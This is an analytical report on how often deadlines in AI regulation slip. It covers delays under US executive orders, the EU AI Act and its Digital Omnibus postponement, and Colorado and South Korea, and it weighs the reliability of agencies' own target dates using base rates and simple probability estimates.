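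The White House's recommendation to Congress for a federal AI law arrived on 20 March 2026, although the order set no deadline for it. It took 99 days, while the order allowed 90 days for the three duties that agencies missed. This is an exception to the pattern Stanford found in earlier AI orders, where agencies carried out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them, or at least left more public evidence of having done so.

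WLF's commentary argues that the administration has shifted its attention from agencies to Congress. If so, the missing documents matter less to the White House than they did in December 2025 and are less likely to arrive in any given month. The FTC's July proposal is evidence against this, since an agency that had dropped the task would probably not have asked for public comment. The shift may have affected some duties and not others. A final FTC statement seems more likely to appear in the coming months than Commerce's list of state laws.

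### The record so far

The table shows what happened to each task. It uses the date on the document where there is one. GAO confirms the month for the two January 2025 tasks.

| Order | Task | Due | Arrived | Days late | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OMB memorandum on regulating AI | 10 Aug 2019 | 17 Nov 2020 | 465 | The memorandum |
| December 2020 | List of staff rotation programmes | 17 Jan 2021 | Between Dec 2023 and July 2025 | Over 1,000 | GAO |
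| October 2023 | 69 tasks of the first 180 days | Up to 27 Apr 2024 | 49 confirmed | Unknown | Stanford HAI |
| January 2025 | Revised OMB memoranda | 24 Mar 2025 | 3 Apr 2025 | 10 | GAO |
| January 2025 | AI Action Plan | 22 July 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 1 | GAO |
| July 2025 | Guidance on buying AI models | 20 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 21 | The guidance |
| December 2025 | Justice Department task force | 10 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | 1 day early | WLF |
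| December 2025 | Commerce list of state laws | 11 Mar 2026 | No | 269 so far | WLF, to June |
| December 2025 | Commerce broadband notice | 11 Mar 2026 | No | 269 so far | Broadband Breakfast, to September |
| December 2025 | FTC policy statement | 11 Mar 2026 | Proposal only, 1 July | 269 so far | FTC, to July |
| June 2026 | Framework for testing models | 1 Aug 2026 | 3 Aug, unpublished | 0 to 2 | An official, to CBS News |

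The count treats the three missing documents as still open on 5 December 2026, because nobody has reported their publication. It also leaves out two other AI orders that Trump signed in July 2025, on data centres and exports, as well as the minor tasks that orders often contain and nobody outside the government follows. Reporters are more likely to write about a missed deadline than a met one, so the record probably looks somewhat worse than it is.

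Leaving aside the large group from 2023, for which most delivery dates are unknown, the table has ten single tasks. These are the shares completed by various dates:

| Set of tasks | Tasks | On time | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders since January 2025 | 8 | 1 (13%) | 5 (63%) | 5 (63%) | 5 (63%) |
| The same, plus 2019 and 2020 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) |

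The on-time share since January 2025 depends on differences of a day or two. The Action Plan came out one day late, and the testing framework may have been up to two days late. If the advisers submitted the plan on time and officials finished the framework by 1 August, the share rises from 13% to 38%. The 30-day share is not affected by such small differences, so it is the better one to use. It would fall from 63% to 50% if a framework had to be public to count.

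Tasks either arrived within three weeks of the deadline or took more than six months beyond it. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, EPA was more likely to finish an overdue task in the second year than in the first. The four late tasks that arrived since 2025 were at most 1, 2, 10 and 21 days late, an average of under nine days, whereas agencies with statutory deadlines finished an average of 386 days late. Both averages leave out unfinished work. Counting the three missing documents as 269 days late raises the average for AI orders to at least 120 days.

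Five of the ten tasks became a month overdue, and none of those five arrived in the following five months. The sample is too small to conclude that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a common remedy for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. This puts the chance that a task a month overdue will arrive within the next five months at (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%. Agencies carried out 11% of GAO's recommendations in 19 months, which suggests that 14% in five months is not especially pessimistic for old tasks. If a proposal counts as an arrival, the estimate rises to (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 29%, because the FTC released its proposal on day 112.

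### How wide the range should be

Eight tasks are too few to give a precise rate. If their outcomes were independent, like coin tosses, the usual 95% range would be 31% to 86% for the 30-day share of 63%, and 2% to 47% for the on-time share of 13%.

But the tasks aren't independent. Commerce's list, its broadband notice and the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding all depend on the same judgment about which state laws are onerous, so a single disagreement inside the White House could delay all three. Tasks within one order also share a president, a drafting team and political conditions. Three missed deadlines from the December order are therefore weaker evidence than three from different orders.

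A rough correction is to treat each order as one observation. The shares of tasks completed within 30 days were 0% for 2019, 0% for 2020, 71% for 2023 (using Stanford's confirmations, some of which may have come after 30 days), 100% for January 2025, 100% for July 2025, 25% for December 2025 and 100% for June 2026. The average is 57%, close to the simple count, but the 95% range now runs from 13% to 100%. Seven orders are too little data to rule out much, so a forecaster should be willing to move the estimate far from 57% based on details of the task.

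### Internal documents and acts that invite a lawsuit

The kind of task is the most useful of those details. Five of the eight tasks since January 2025 were documents or arrangements that the government could complete without anyone else's agreement: the revised memoranda, the Action Plan, the purchasing guidance, the Justice Department's task force and the voluntary testing framework. By the official account, the government finished all five within three weeks of their deadlines. The other three, none of which has arrived, were acts that states or companies could contest, because they would declare state laws onerous, threaten to withhold federal money or set out when federal law overrides state law.

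If the kind of task made no difference, the three failures would have a 1 in 56 chance of falling on exactly these three tasks. But all three come from the December order. If one cause delayed them all, they count as one failure among six cases, with a 1 in 6 chance of being the contestable one. That alone is weak evidence that the kind of task matters.

There are still good reasons to believe the difference is real. Axios noted that the agencies had to come up with novel policies, on a tight timeline, that would stand up in court. A memorandum to other agencies rarely has to meet that test. The December 2025 order also required finished acts within 90 days, whereas Biden's order, in a comparable case, gave Commerce 90 days only to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. Commerce had published the proposal by 29 January 2024,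 and the order set no deadline for the slow work of answering comments and writing a final rule. If a proposal were enough, the FTC's statement would count as delivered in July 2026, 112 days late.

Internal documents can also miss their deadlines. OMB's memorandum and the staff rotation list, required by the 2019 and 2020 executive orders, needed no outside approval, but they came 465 and more than 1,000 days late. Fewer people were tracking agencies' work then. Stanford began publishing its checks on compliance in December 2022, and Congress responded with hearings and requests for regular updates. More agencies met their requirements after that.

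### Executive orders on other subjects

Counts of deadlines in executive orders outside AI are rare. The closest comparison is Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021, which GAO audited in April 2024. GAO looked at 55 leadership and oversight requirements and found that agencies had fully completed 49 and partly completed five, while one did not apply. That is 91% fully completed among the 54 that applied. But GAO measured this almost three years after the signing, when most of the deadlines were long past, so the figure doesn't show how many were met on time.

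The cybersecurity figure is therefore evidence about whether agencies complete tasks at all. It fits what GAO and Stanford found for Biden's AI order, where agencies completed at least 71% of the early tasks and perhaps nearly all of them. A single administration backed each order throughout the period the auditors examined. Both orders also consisted largely of guidance, reports and internal reforms, so they are of little help in forecasting documents like Commerce's list of state laws.

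## How often do AI deadlines slip in Europe and in US states?

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of whether governments meet their dates because it sets deadlines for the officials who must prepare for it and start dates for the companies that must comply. Officials and standards bodies missed all four of their main deadlines that have come due, three of them by more than six months. The companies' duties slipped less often, as three of the five main groups of duties began on their original date and legislators postponed the other two before they could begin.

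### The schedule

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring began on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* confirms that they took effect that month. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025. Transparency duties, which help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, began on 2 August 2026.

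The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI. A stand-alone system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. An embedded system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as some medical devices. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

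### Deadlines for officials

The EU AI Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a code of practice that shows developers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. The code came out on 10 July 2025, 69 days late but 23 days before those duties took effect.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the Act. Several had still not done so when the Commission, the EU's executive body, missed its own deadline in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026), which made them at least 184 days late. A duty shared by 27 governments is hard to complete on time because it is complete only when the slowest one finishes. If each government had a 90% chance of being on time, independently of the others, all 27 would be on time with a probability of 0.9^27, or about 6%. So a forecaster should check whether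 a question asks about all the member states or most of them.

The Commission itself missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) recounts that a week before the deadline, a senior official, Renate Nikolay, signalled a possible delay and stressed that the guidance had to provide legal certainty. The Commission then confirmed to the news site Euractiv that it would delay the guidelines again, which CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) counts as a second missed deadline. Officials said they needed more time to incorporate feedback from outside groups.

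The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, 106 days late. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission moved the closing date for comments from 23 June to 23 July and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted it by 5 December, 306 days after the deadline. As with the FTC's policy statement, the length of the delay depends on whether a draft counts as an arrival.

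The longest delay is in the technical standards, which are detailed specifications for tasks such as risk management and cybersecurity, written by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it counts as complying with the matching duty in the Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June 2025.

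In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public comment stage, called the Enquiry, went well. The new target was the last quarter of 2026.

The first standard, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI work, came out in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a significant milestone. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was more than 17 months after the original deadline. A week later, the other standards were still in development.

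### How the high-risk dates came to move

By the autumn of 2025, the standards were due in October 2026 at the earliest, but the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin on 2 August 2026. Companies would have had to interpret the Act themselves and often redo the work once the standards appeared. The guidelines were not ready either, and some countries had no enforcement authority.

Because the dates were in the law, the Commission could only propose amendments, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to approve the same text. On 19 November 2025, after drafts had leaked, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The Commission's reasons included the missing standards and delays in naming national authorities.

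The proposal did not simply choose a later date. As CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the duties would begin a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support, such as its own guidelines, were available. Companies would get six months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones. There were also latest possible dates, so that the duties would begin even if the standards never came. For stand-alone systems, the start date would have been whichever came first:

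- six months after the Commission's confirmation
- 2 December 2027

Under this plan, forecasting the start date would have meant predicting when the standards would be ready and how strictly the Commission would judge their readiness. Parliament and the Council wanted fixed dates, according to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*. They dropped the condition and kept the latest dates, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

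Both institutions had to finish before 2 August 2026. Otherwise, the old duties would begin automatically, even though almost everyone involved expected a postponement. The Council said the negotiators gave this part of the package the "utmost priority".

| Step | Date | Days left before 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the changes | 19 November 2025 | 256 |
| Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agree | 7 May 2026 | 87 |
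| Parliament approves | 16 June 2026 | 47 |
| Council approves | 29 June 2026 | 34 |
| Date of the regulation | 8 July 2026 | 25 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 24 July 2026 | 9 |
| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | 6 |

The whole process took 250 of the 256 days available. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The steps after the political agreement still took 81 days. By 7 May a forecaster could be fairly sure that the change would pass, but it could have taken effect a week too late if translation or publication had run over. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes publication as coming "at the very last minute".

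### Missed dates and moved dates

The Commission missed its deadline for publishing the guidelines and still has to publish them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties before their original date of 2 August 2026, so no company missed that deadline.

Guidelines and start dates also slip for opposite reasons. A guideline is late if officials do too little, while a start date written into law takes effect automatically unless legislators amend it in time. The forecast for the guidelines therefore depended on how fast the Commission works, and the one for the start date on whether Parliament and the Council would finish the amendment before 2 August.

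Forecasters get more warning when legislators move a date, because legislators have to do it in public. Anyone following the Omnibus saw a formal proposal more than eight months before the date, then a political agreement and two votes. For the guidelines, the best public sign of a delay was an official's remark seven days before the deadline.

Moved deadlines are easier to miss in a retrospective count. Someone who looks up the AI Act in 2028 will find a start date of 2 December 2027. If the duties begin that day, they will appear to have started on time, though they will have begun 487 days after the original date. Anyone collecting such cases should therefore take each date from the law as first passed. The Commission moved the deadline for the standards after it had already expired, so measuring from the new date would hide four months of delay.

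### Colorado

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024, due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and health care. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations, and lawmakers tried to amend it in 2025 but could not agree on the substance. In a special session that August, they changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*, 2025).

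The postponement was meant to give lawmakers time to rewrite the law in their next regular session. They did so in May 2026, after xAI had sued and a court had blocked enforcement. Polis signed the new law on 14 May, 47 days before the old one was due to take effect. According to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026), the new version drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, and relies on disclosure instead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

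Colorado's 2026 bill can be read as a second postponement of the state's AI law or as a repeal. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the bill as repealing significant portions of the law and further delaying its effective date. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) says that the 2024 law will never take effect, because the new one repeals and replaces it. A forecasting question about when "Colorado's AI Act" begins could therefore resolve as 334 days late or as never.

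Colorado's new date looks firmer than the two before it. The regular session begins in January, after the law takes effect, so lawmakers would need another special session to postpone it again. They have less than four weeks left to do so. A court could still block enforcement.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on the date set by the law. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026). The decrees and detailed rules needed to apply it were ready that day, according to Yoo's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (2026).

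South Korea kept its January 2026 start date partly by delaying enforcement. The government announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Companies have had duties since January 2026, but most face no fines until at least January 2027. The EU gave its companies more time by moving the start date, so a count of slipped deadlines includes the EU's delay but not South Korea's.

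The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those developers began a year later. Legislators wrote this gap into the original law, so it is not a slip.

### How long the delays were

The table measures each delay from the date first set. If the work is unfinished, the delay is measured up to 5 December 2026. For the standards, the starting date is 30 April 2025.

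| Milestone | Who had to act | First date | What happened | Days late or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Standards bodies | April 2025 | One harmonised, the rest unfinished in October 2026 | 584 so far |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Commission and outside experts | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | 69 |
| Naming national authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Several missing in February 2026 | At least 184 |
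| High-risk guidelines | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026, no final version | 306 so far |
| Bans on certain practices | Companies | 2 February 2025 | Began | 0 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Companies | 2 August 2025 | Began | 0 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies | 22 January 2026 | Began | 0 |
| Colorado's AI law | Companies | 1 February 2026 | Replaced by a law starting 1 January 2027 | 334 |
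| Transparency duties | Companies | 2 August 2026 | Began | 0 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone | Companies | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | 487 |
| High-risk duties, embedded | Companies | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | 366 |

The median delay for the four official tasks is at least 245 days. Counting a draft guideline and a single finished standard as arrivals would lower that minimum to 145 days. The median for the seven start dates is zero because four of them held. The other three moved by a median of 366 days. Legislators also gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, and counting that as a separate start date would raise the median for start dates from zero to 61 days.

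The table leaves out the regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Each member state had to have one by 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year. Governments can therefore also postpone their own duties by law, although the main official tasks ran late without a legal extension.

None of the four official European tasks was finished within 30 days of its deadline, compared with five of eight tasks under US executive orders since January 2025. The European tasks were probably harder because they needed agreement among many companies, experts or national governments.

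### What so few cases can support

Under the AI Act, officials met none of four deadlines, while three of five start dates for companies held. If both kinds of date were equally likely to hold, all three that held would be company dates about one time in eight by chance. This is weak evidence that company dates are more likely to hold, and the cases are not independent. Standards, guidelines and national authorities are parts of the same high-risk system, and one amendment moved both high-risk dates.

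Colorado and South Korea provide less evidence about how often AI deadlines slip than they seem to. Colorado's law is well known partly because the state kept postponing it, and one state is too few to estimate how often US states postpone AI laws. Promised laws without a legal date, such as the UK's AI bill, should not be counted.

It is still plausible that officials miss their deadlines more often than start dates for companies slip, because a start date takes effect unless someone changes it, while officials have to produce a document on time. For an official task under a new AI law, Laplace's rule gives a (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%, chance of being on time. For a start date on companies, using only the AI Act, it gives (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%.

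A forecaster can improve on the 57% by checking whether the documents that companies need are ready. The code of practice for general-purpose models was late but came out before the duties began, and those duties took effect on time. For the transparency duties, the Commission published a code on labelling AI content on 10 June 2026 (Legal Daily, *欧盟出台《人工智能法案》配套细则*, 2026) and guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the start (Piñeiro, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*, 2026). Those duties also began on time. South Korea had its decrees ready. The EU's high-risk duties had neither final guidelines nor harmonised standards, and legislators postponed them.

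### Will the new high-risk dates hold?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus's changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If so, the same problem could return in 2027, and the standards are the best place to look for it.

The quality management standard took about 11 months from its Enquiry, which began in late 2025, to its listing in October 2026. The Commission's original proposal would have given companies six months between the arrival of support and the start of their duties for stand-alone systems. Those duties begin on 2 December 2027, so a standard would need to be listed by 2 June 2027 to leave companies that much time. At the quality management standard's pace, it would have had to enter its Enquiry by early July 2026. A standard that enters in January 2027 would be listed at about the time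 the duties begin. This pace comes from one standard, and the emergency measures may speed up the others.

Another postponement would also take time to become law. If it took 250 days again, the Commission would have to propose it by about 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. Legislators might move faster on a bill that changed only the date, so if the Commission proposed nothing that spring, the deadline would be more likely to hold but could still slip.

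## How far can officials' own dates and promises be trusted?

Officials' dates for their own decisions are forecasts, and they are usually too early. Groseclose (1994) found in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda* that EPA missed 86% of the self-imposed dates it published between 1989 and 1992 for proposing clean air rules. Officials' dates are still useful, because an error that usually runs in one direction is easier to correct than a random one. Promises without a date, such as "soon" or "in the future", are much less useful.

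### What a target date is

Most official dates for US rules come from the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules. Each agency writes its own entries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2024) explains that an active rule is one the agency expects to act on within 12 months, and that its entry gives a projected date for the next step, typically a month and year. Agencies can also list a rule as long-term or "inactive", which doesn't commit them to acting on it soon. They face no penalty for issuing a rule they never listed, and they never finish some of the rules they do list.

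Agencies have a reason to publish unrealistically early dates. Groseclose argues that EPA could easily have produced more realistic ones, but that would have meant admitting in advance that it would miss deadlines set by Congress and the courts, and telling powerful groups that their favoured rules had to wait. Agencies are also tempted to say little about coming rules, because opponents who learn of a rule late have less time to organise against it.

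The Agenda itself is usually published late. The law requires agencies to publish their lists in April and October. Of the 30 editions due from 2009 to 2023, only the one for spring 2010 appeared in the Federal Register in the right month, and the government never published a separate spring edition in 2012. The fall 2023 edition appeared there on 9 February 2024. The online version usually goes up a few days or weeks earlier, but some of the dates in a new edition may already be months old.

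### How accurate the dates are

Groseclose compared the dates EPA projected in the Clean Air Act section of seven editions, from October 1989 to October 1992, with what happened. EPA missed its dates for proposed rules by almost five months on average, and those for final rules by nearly four, even though it had already done much of the work on the final rules. Both averages are probably too low, because some rules were still unpublished in October 1992.

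A forecaster who gave each of EPA's dates for proposed rules a 100% chance of being met would have had a Brier score of 0.86 (lower is better), while one who gave each a 14% chance would have scored 0.12. EPA described its dates as "honest estimates" that readers should not treat as commitments. Groseclose thought that honesty had become "a forgotten standard".

EPA also revised more than 80% of its dates, and the new dates were almost six months later on average. The Agenda is supposed to come out every six months, so a rule that EPA listed in April as six months away could easily still be almost six months away in October. A forecaster should therefore check old editions to see how often a rule's date has already moved. Old editions also help to catch rules that disappear. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, noted that entries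 sometimes vanish from the Agenda without explanation.

More recent evidence is patchier but points the same way. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Fall 2015 Regulatory Agenda is Out; Clock is Ticking* lists rules that had slipped since an earlier edition of the agenda. Several had slipped by two or three months, and EPA's final rule on landfill emissions had slipped by 14, from May 2015 to July 2016. The center campaigns for stronger regulation and picked out delayed rules, so its list indicates how long delays can be but not how common they are.

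Agencies can also run late on political priorities. E&E News' *EPA falls behind schedule for repealing endangerment finding* reported that EPA was behind on one of the Trump administration's most important deregulatory measures, the repeal of its 2009 finding that climate pollution threatens public health. The reason for the delay was unclear. A government shutdown had just ended, but EPA had kept its rule-writing staff at work throughout.

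### Target dates for rules with a legal deadline

Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, tested whether an agency's own date is more reliable when Congress has also set a deadline. For federal rules proposed over a ten-year period, they examined whether agencies finished each rule and how far the finishing date was from the agency's own forecast.

Lavertu and Yackee found that agencies were more likely to finish a rule if Congress had set a deadline, but their target dates for those rules were less accurate. Agencies were also more likely to publish a target date for finishing these rules, and Lavertu and Yackee argue that this commitment is why they finished more of them. The result fits the Interior Department's record. Agencies finished these rules later than they had first forecast.

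Deadlines can speed up rules and still increase delay, if delay is measured from the agency's own target date. Suppose an agency would normally take 24 months to finish a rule and announces a target of 20, so it is four months late. If Congress instead demands the rule in 12 months, the agency announces a target of 12 and finishes in 21. The rule comes three months sooner but is nine months late. Atherley's study for the R Street Institute calls the increase in delay a paradox, but it is consistent with Gersen and O'Connell's finding that deadlines speed up rules.

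The accuracy gap may also come partly from which rules get a date. An agency with no legal deadline can wait until a rule is nearly ready before naming a date, but an agency with a deadline may have to name a date for a rule it has barely started.

Groseclose found less difference between rules with and without statutory deadlines. About 44% of the EPA rules he studied had one, and EPA missed and postponed the target dates for these rules about as often as for the others. But he counted how often EPA missed its dates in one programme, while Lavertu and Yackee measured the size of the error across the government. A deadline could make the errors larger while barely changing how often dates were missed, since that rate was already very high. So a forecaster who sees both a legal deadline and a matching target date should raise the chance that the rule will eventually come but trust the target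 date less, because the agency may simply have copied it from the law.

### Why agencies miss dates they set themselves

The office that wants a rule does not control everyone who has to approve it. Groseclose cites a survey of EPA staff in which finishing on time mattered much more to the office in charge of a rule than to the other offices on the working group. Some of those other offices could use delay to win concessions because they were not held responsible for it. White House review then added time, which EPA put at 50 to 100 days per rule in 1984 and 1985. Staff also expected somebody to attack whatever they decided, so they often chose to study the question further.

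An agency faces almost no consequences for missing a target date, but it can be sued for missing a date it wrote into a binding regulation. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, found only a handful of these binding dates and asked why an agency would take that risk. One reason is to tie a future administration to the current one's policy. Another is to convince companies that the agency will enforce a rule, so that they comply without being forced to. Agencies sometimes miss these deadlines too, but most courts that have considered them have held that they are mandatory. A forecaster should treat such a date more like a deadline from Congress than like an entry in the Agenda.

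### When agencies beat their dates

Agencies sometimes finish early if they risk losing a rule by being late. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, describes the spring of 2024, when he ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can, with only a simple majority in the Senate, strike down rules finished in the last 60 legislative days of the previous session. The Biden administration wanted its main rules out before that period, which turned out to begin on 16 August 2024.

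OIRA finished reviewing 81 final rules in April 2024 and only four in May. Ten of the 81 came from EPA, and five of those came out before a date that EPA had listed in the Agenda. EPA had listed its rule on how to evaluate chemical risks for November 2024 and published it on 3 May. Its rule on greenhouse gases from power plants was due in June. When EPA set that date, it had just pushed the proposal back from March to April 2023, and an analyst quoted in E&E News' *White House releases latest regulatory plans* called the June date a "shocking lack of ambition". EPA published the final rule on 9 May.

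Revesz has an interest in presenting this as a success, but his figures come from OIRA's public database, and they show how unusual it was. The table gives the share of final-year rules that OIRA finished reviewing in each part of the year, for the last four presidential terms that ended in a change of party.

| Final year | January–April | May–September | October–20 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2008 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
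| Obama, 2016 | 17% | 34% | 48% |
| Trump, 2020 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Biden, 2024 | 52% | 17% | 31% |

The other three administrations left almost half of their final-year rules until October or later. Even so, all four finished a disproportionate share of their rules in their last year, and for the first Trump administration that share was 51%. So a target date deserves more trust if it falls shortly before the agency would lose control of the rule. Revesz says delays are more common than early finishes.

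A rule may be published weeks or months after the White House approves it. EPA finalised its rule on emissions from oil and gas sites on 2 December 2023, but the Federal Register did not publish it until 8 March 2024, 97 days later. OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, then pushed agencies to move faster. Half of the 81 rules it cleared in April 2024 were published by 3 May, and all of them by 20 May. Of the ten rules it cleared in April 2023, when there was no rush, the last was published on 4 August.

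### What it means if a rule is not listed

Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, studied more than 30 years of rules and found that about 70% of proposed rules had not appeared in the Agenda before publication. They also found signs that agencies consider Congress, but not the president, when timing their disclosures. The 70% includes many routine rules, however. Nou and Stiglitz also cite Curtis Copeland's narrower count, in which 94% of 88 significant rules proposed in the first half of 2014 had been in the previous edition. Of 22 probably significant rules from independent agencies, only seven (32%) had any earlier entry.

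The difference matters for AI because the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission are both independent agencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a significant rule a 20% chance of being proposed in the next six months, then finds that the Agenda does not list it. Suppose also that agencies list 10% of the rules that they are not about to propose. For an ordinary agency the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.06) / (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 2%

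For an independent agency, replacing 0.06 with 0.68 gives 16%. The missing entry nearly rules out a proposal from the first agency but is only weak evidence against one from the independent agency. The 20% and 10% are invented, and Copeland's sample of independent agencies is small, but the gap is large enough to persist under different assumptions.

An agenda entry is also weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Unified Agenda of regulatory actions*, most active rules in any edition are carried over from earlier ones. The spring 2025 edition was partly an exception, with 868 active rules appearing for the first time, compared with 275 in the last Biden edition.

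### Promises without a date

The UK government has promised an AI law several times. Labour's election manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate in the following year. By February 2025 ministers had delayed the bill from before Christmas to the summer, and in June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year because they wanted a broader bill. At the end of 2025, 532 days after the King's Speech, the government had still not introduced one.

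The most useful sign in this case was the bill's absence from the list of bills. The government also said only that it would "seek to establish" a law, not that it had one. When it switched to a broader bill, it changed what it was promising as well as the date, so work on the narrow version no longer brought the law much closer.

The US Commerce Department was vaguer on 13 May 2025, when it announced that it would rescind a Biden administration rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and issue a replacement "in the future". It did not issue one in 2025. In November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, it published the interim final rule on AI chips, which closes a loophole in the existing controls. That rule is much narrower than the old one, which sorted all countries into three groups, so it may not count as the replacement.

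Neither promise can be scored as it stands, because "in the future" sets no deadline. A forecaster can turn such a phrase into a date before the outcome is known. If "very soon" means within 30 days, the FTC's April 2026 remark about its AI policy statement was wrong, because even the proposed version took 68 days. A promise that names a season, like the one about broadband guidance, is easier to check.

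### When agencies choose to announce

Gersen and O'Connell (2009), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used 25 years of data to test the belief, held by many people in Washington, that governments release unwelcome decisions on Friday afternoons and before holidays. They concluded that it is wrong or at least seriously incomplete. Agencies must publish almost all their policy decisions, and interest groups watch the Federal Register whatever the day. On 28 December 2006, the Food and Drug Administration announced that it considered milk and meat from cloned animals safe, and the notice still got plenty of attention.

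Gersen and O'Connell think timing rarely hides a decision but can make it more expensive to follow and respond to. An agency that publishes during a holiday forces groups to keep staff at work, and those that can't afford to may miss their chance to react. They also cite a study which found that presidents are less likely to sign uncontroversial executive orders on Fridays. Such habits might shift a decision by a few days, which can determine the outcome of a market contract that expires on a Friday evening but hardly matters for a forecast covering several months.

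Cancellations are easier to miss. On 31 December 2003 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration dropped proposed rules on tuberculosis that had been years in the making, and no major newspaper reported it. A forecaster who relied on the news would have kept treating the rules as late after they had been cancelled.

### Which statements deserve the most weight

The table ranks official statements by how far a forecaster should trust the date in them, starting with the most reliable.

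| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Start date written into a law | Four of the seven AI start dates held, and legislators moved the other three |
| Scheduled event | The White House postponed a signing in May 2026 hours before it began, and the president signed within two weeks |
| Published target date | EPA met 14% of its dates for proposed rules and was almost five months late on average |
| Promise for a season | The broadband guidance came on time but covered only some uses |
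| "Soon" or "in the future" | The FTC took 68 days to publish a proposal, and Commerce took 18 months to publish a narrower rule |

The middle of this ranking is the least certain. Scheduled events are placed where they are mostly because officials don't usually invite guests to a signing until the text is nearly finished, since one postponed ceremony is not enough to estimate a base rate. The one promise that gave a season was partly kept, which is better than EPA's record with its target dates, but one case is not enough to rank such promises higher.

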